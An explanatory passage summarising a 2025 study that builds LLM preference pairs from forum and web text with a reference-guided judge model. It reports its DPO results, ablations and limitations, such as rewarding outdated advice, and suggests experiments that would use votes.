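Forum text also contains information that doesn't depend on votes. Someone who writes a detailed answer or review has chosen what readers need to know. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, turn such text into preference pairs:

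1. A language model reads a piece of text and writes a question that it could answer.
2. The same model discards the question if the text doesn't contain enough information to answer it.
3. The model in training writes several answers to the question.
4. A judge model scores those answers, using the original text as a reference.
5. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair.

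The researchers used 60,000 texts from a large public collection that includes web pages and Stack Exchange, and trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general questions, GPT-4 Turbo then compared the model's answers with its own, with an adjustment for length.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 17.1% |
| DPO with an existing set of questions, no reference texts | 26.6% |
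| Full method | 35.9% |
| Full method without the reference texts | 31.1% |
| Full method with randomly chosen reference texts | 16.7% |

The reference texts account for about half of the gain over ordinary DPO, and most of the rest presumably comes from better questions. Random references removed all the benefit, so the judge must have been using the texts' content. The choice of judge mattered just as much, and replacing it with a leading reward model that hadn't learned to use reference answers lowered the win rate to 16.1%.

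The method leaves out the crowd's corrections as well as its errors. If the reference is an old answer that recommends MD5, the judge may reward answers that repeat the advice, even if 50 people have downvoted it. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't address truthfulness. Their model did worse than the original on a set of maths problems and on coding tasks. Its score on a safety test stayed about the same, even after they added 1,000 unsafe texts.

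They didn't compare their pairs with pairs made from votes, or use votes to choose the reference texts. Stack Exchange would suit both tests because its questions often have several answers. Researchers could train one model with the highest-scoring answer as the reference and another with a random answer, then ask experts which model's answers were more accurate.
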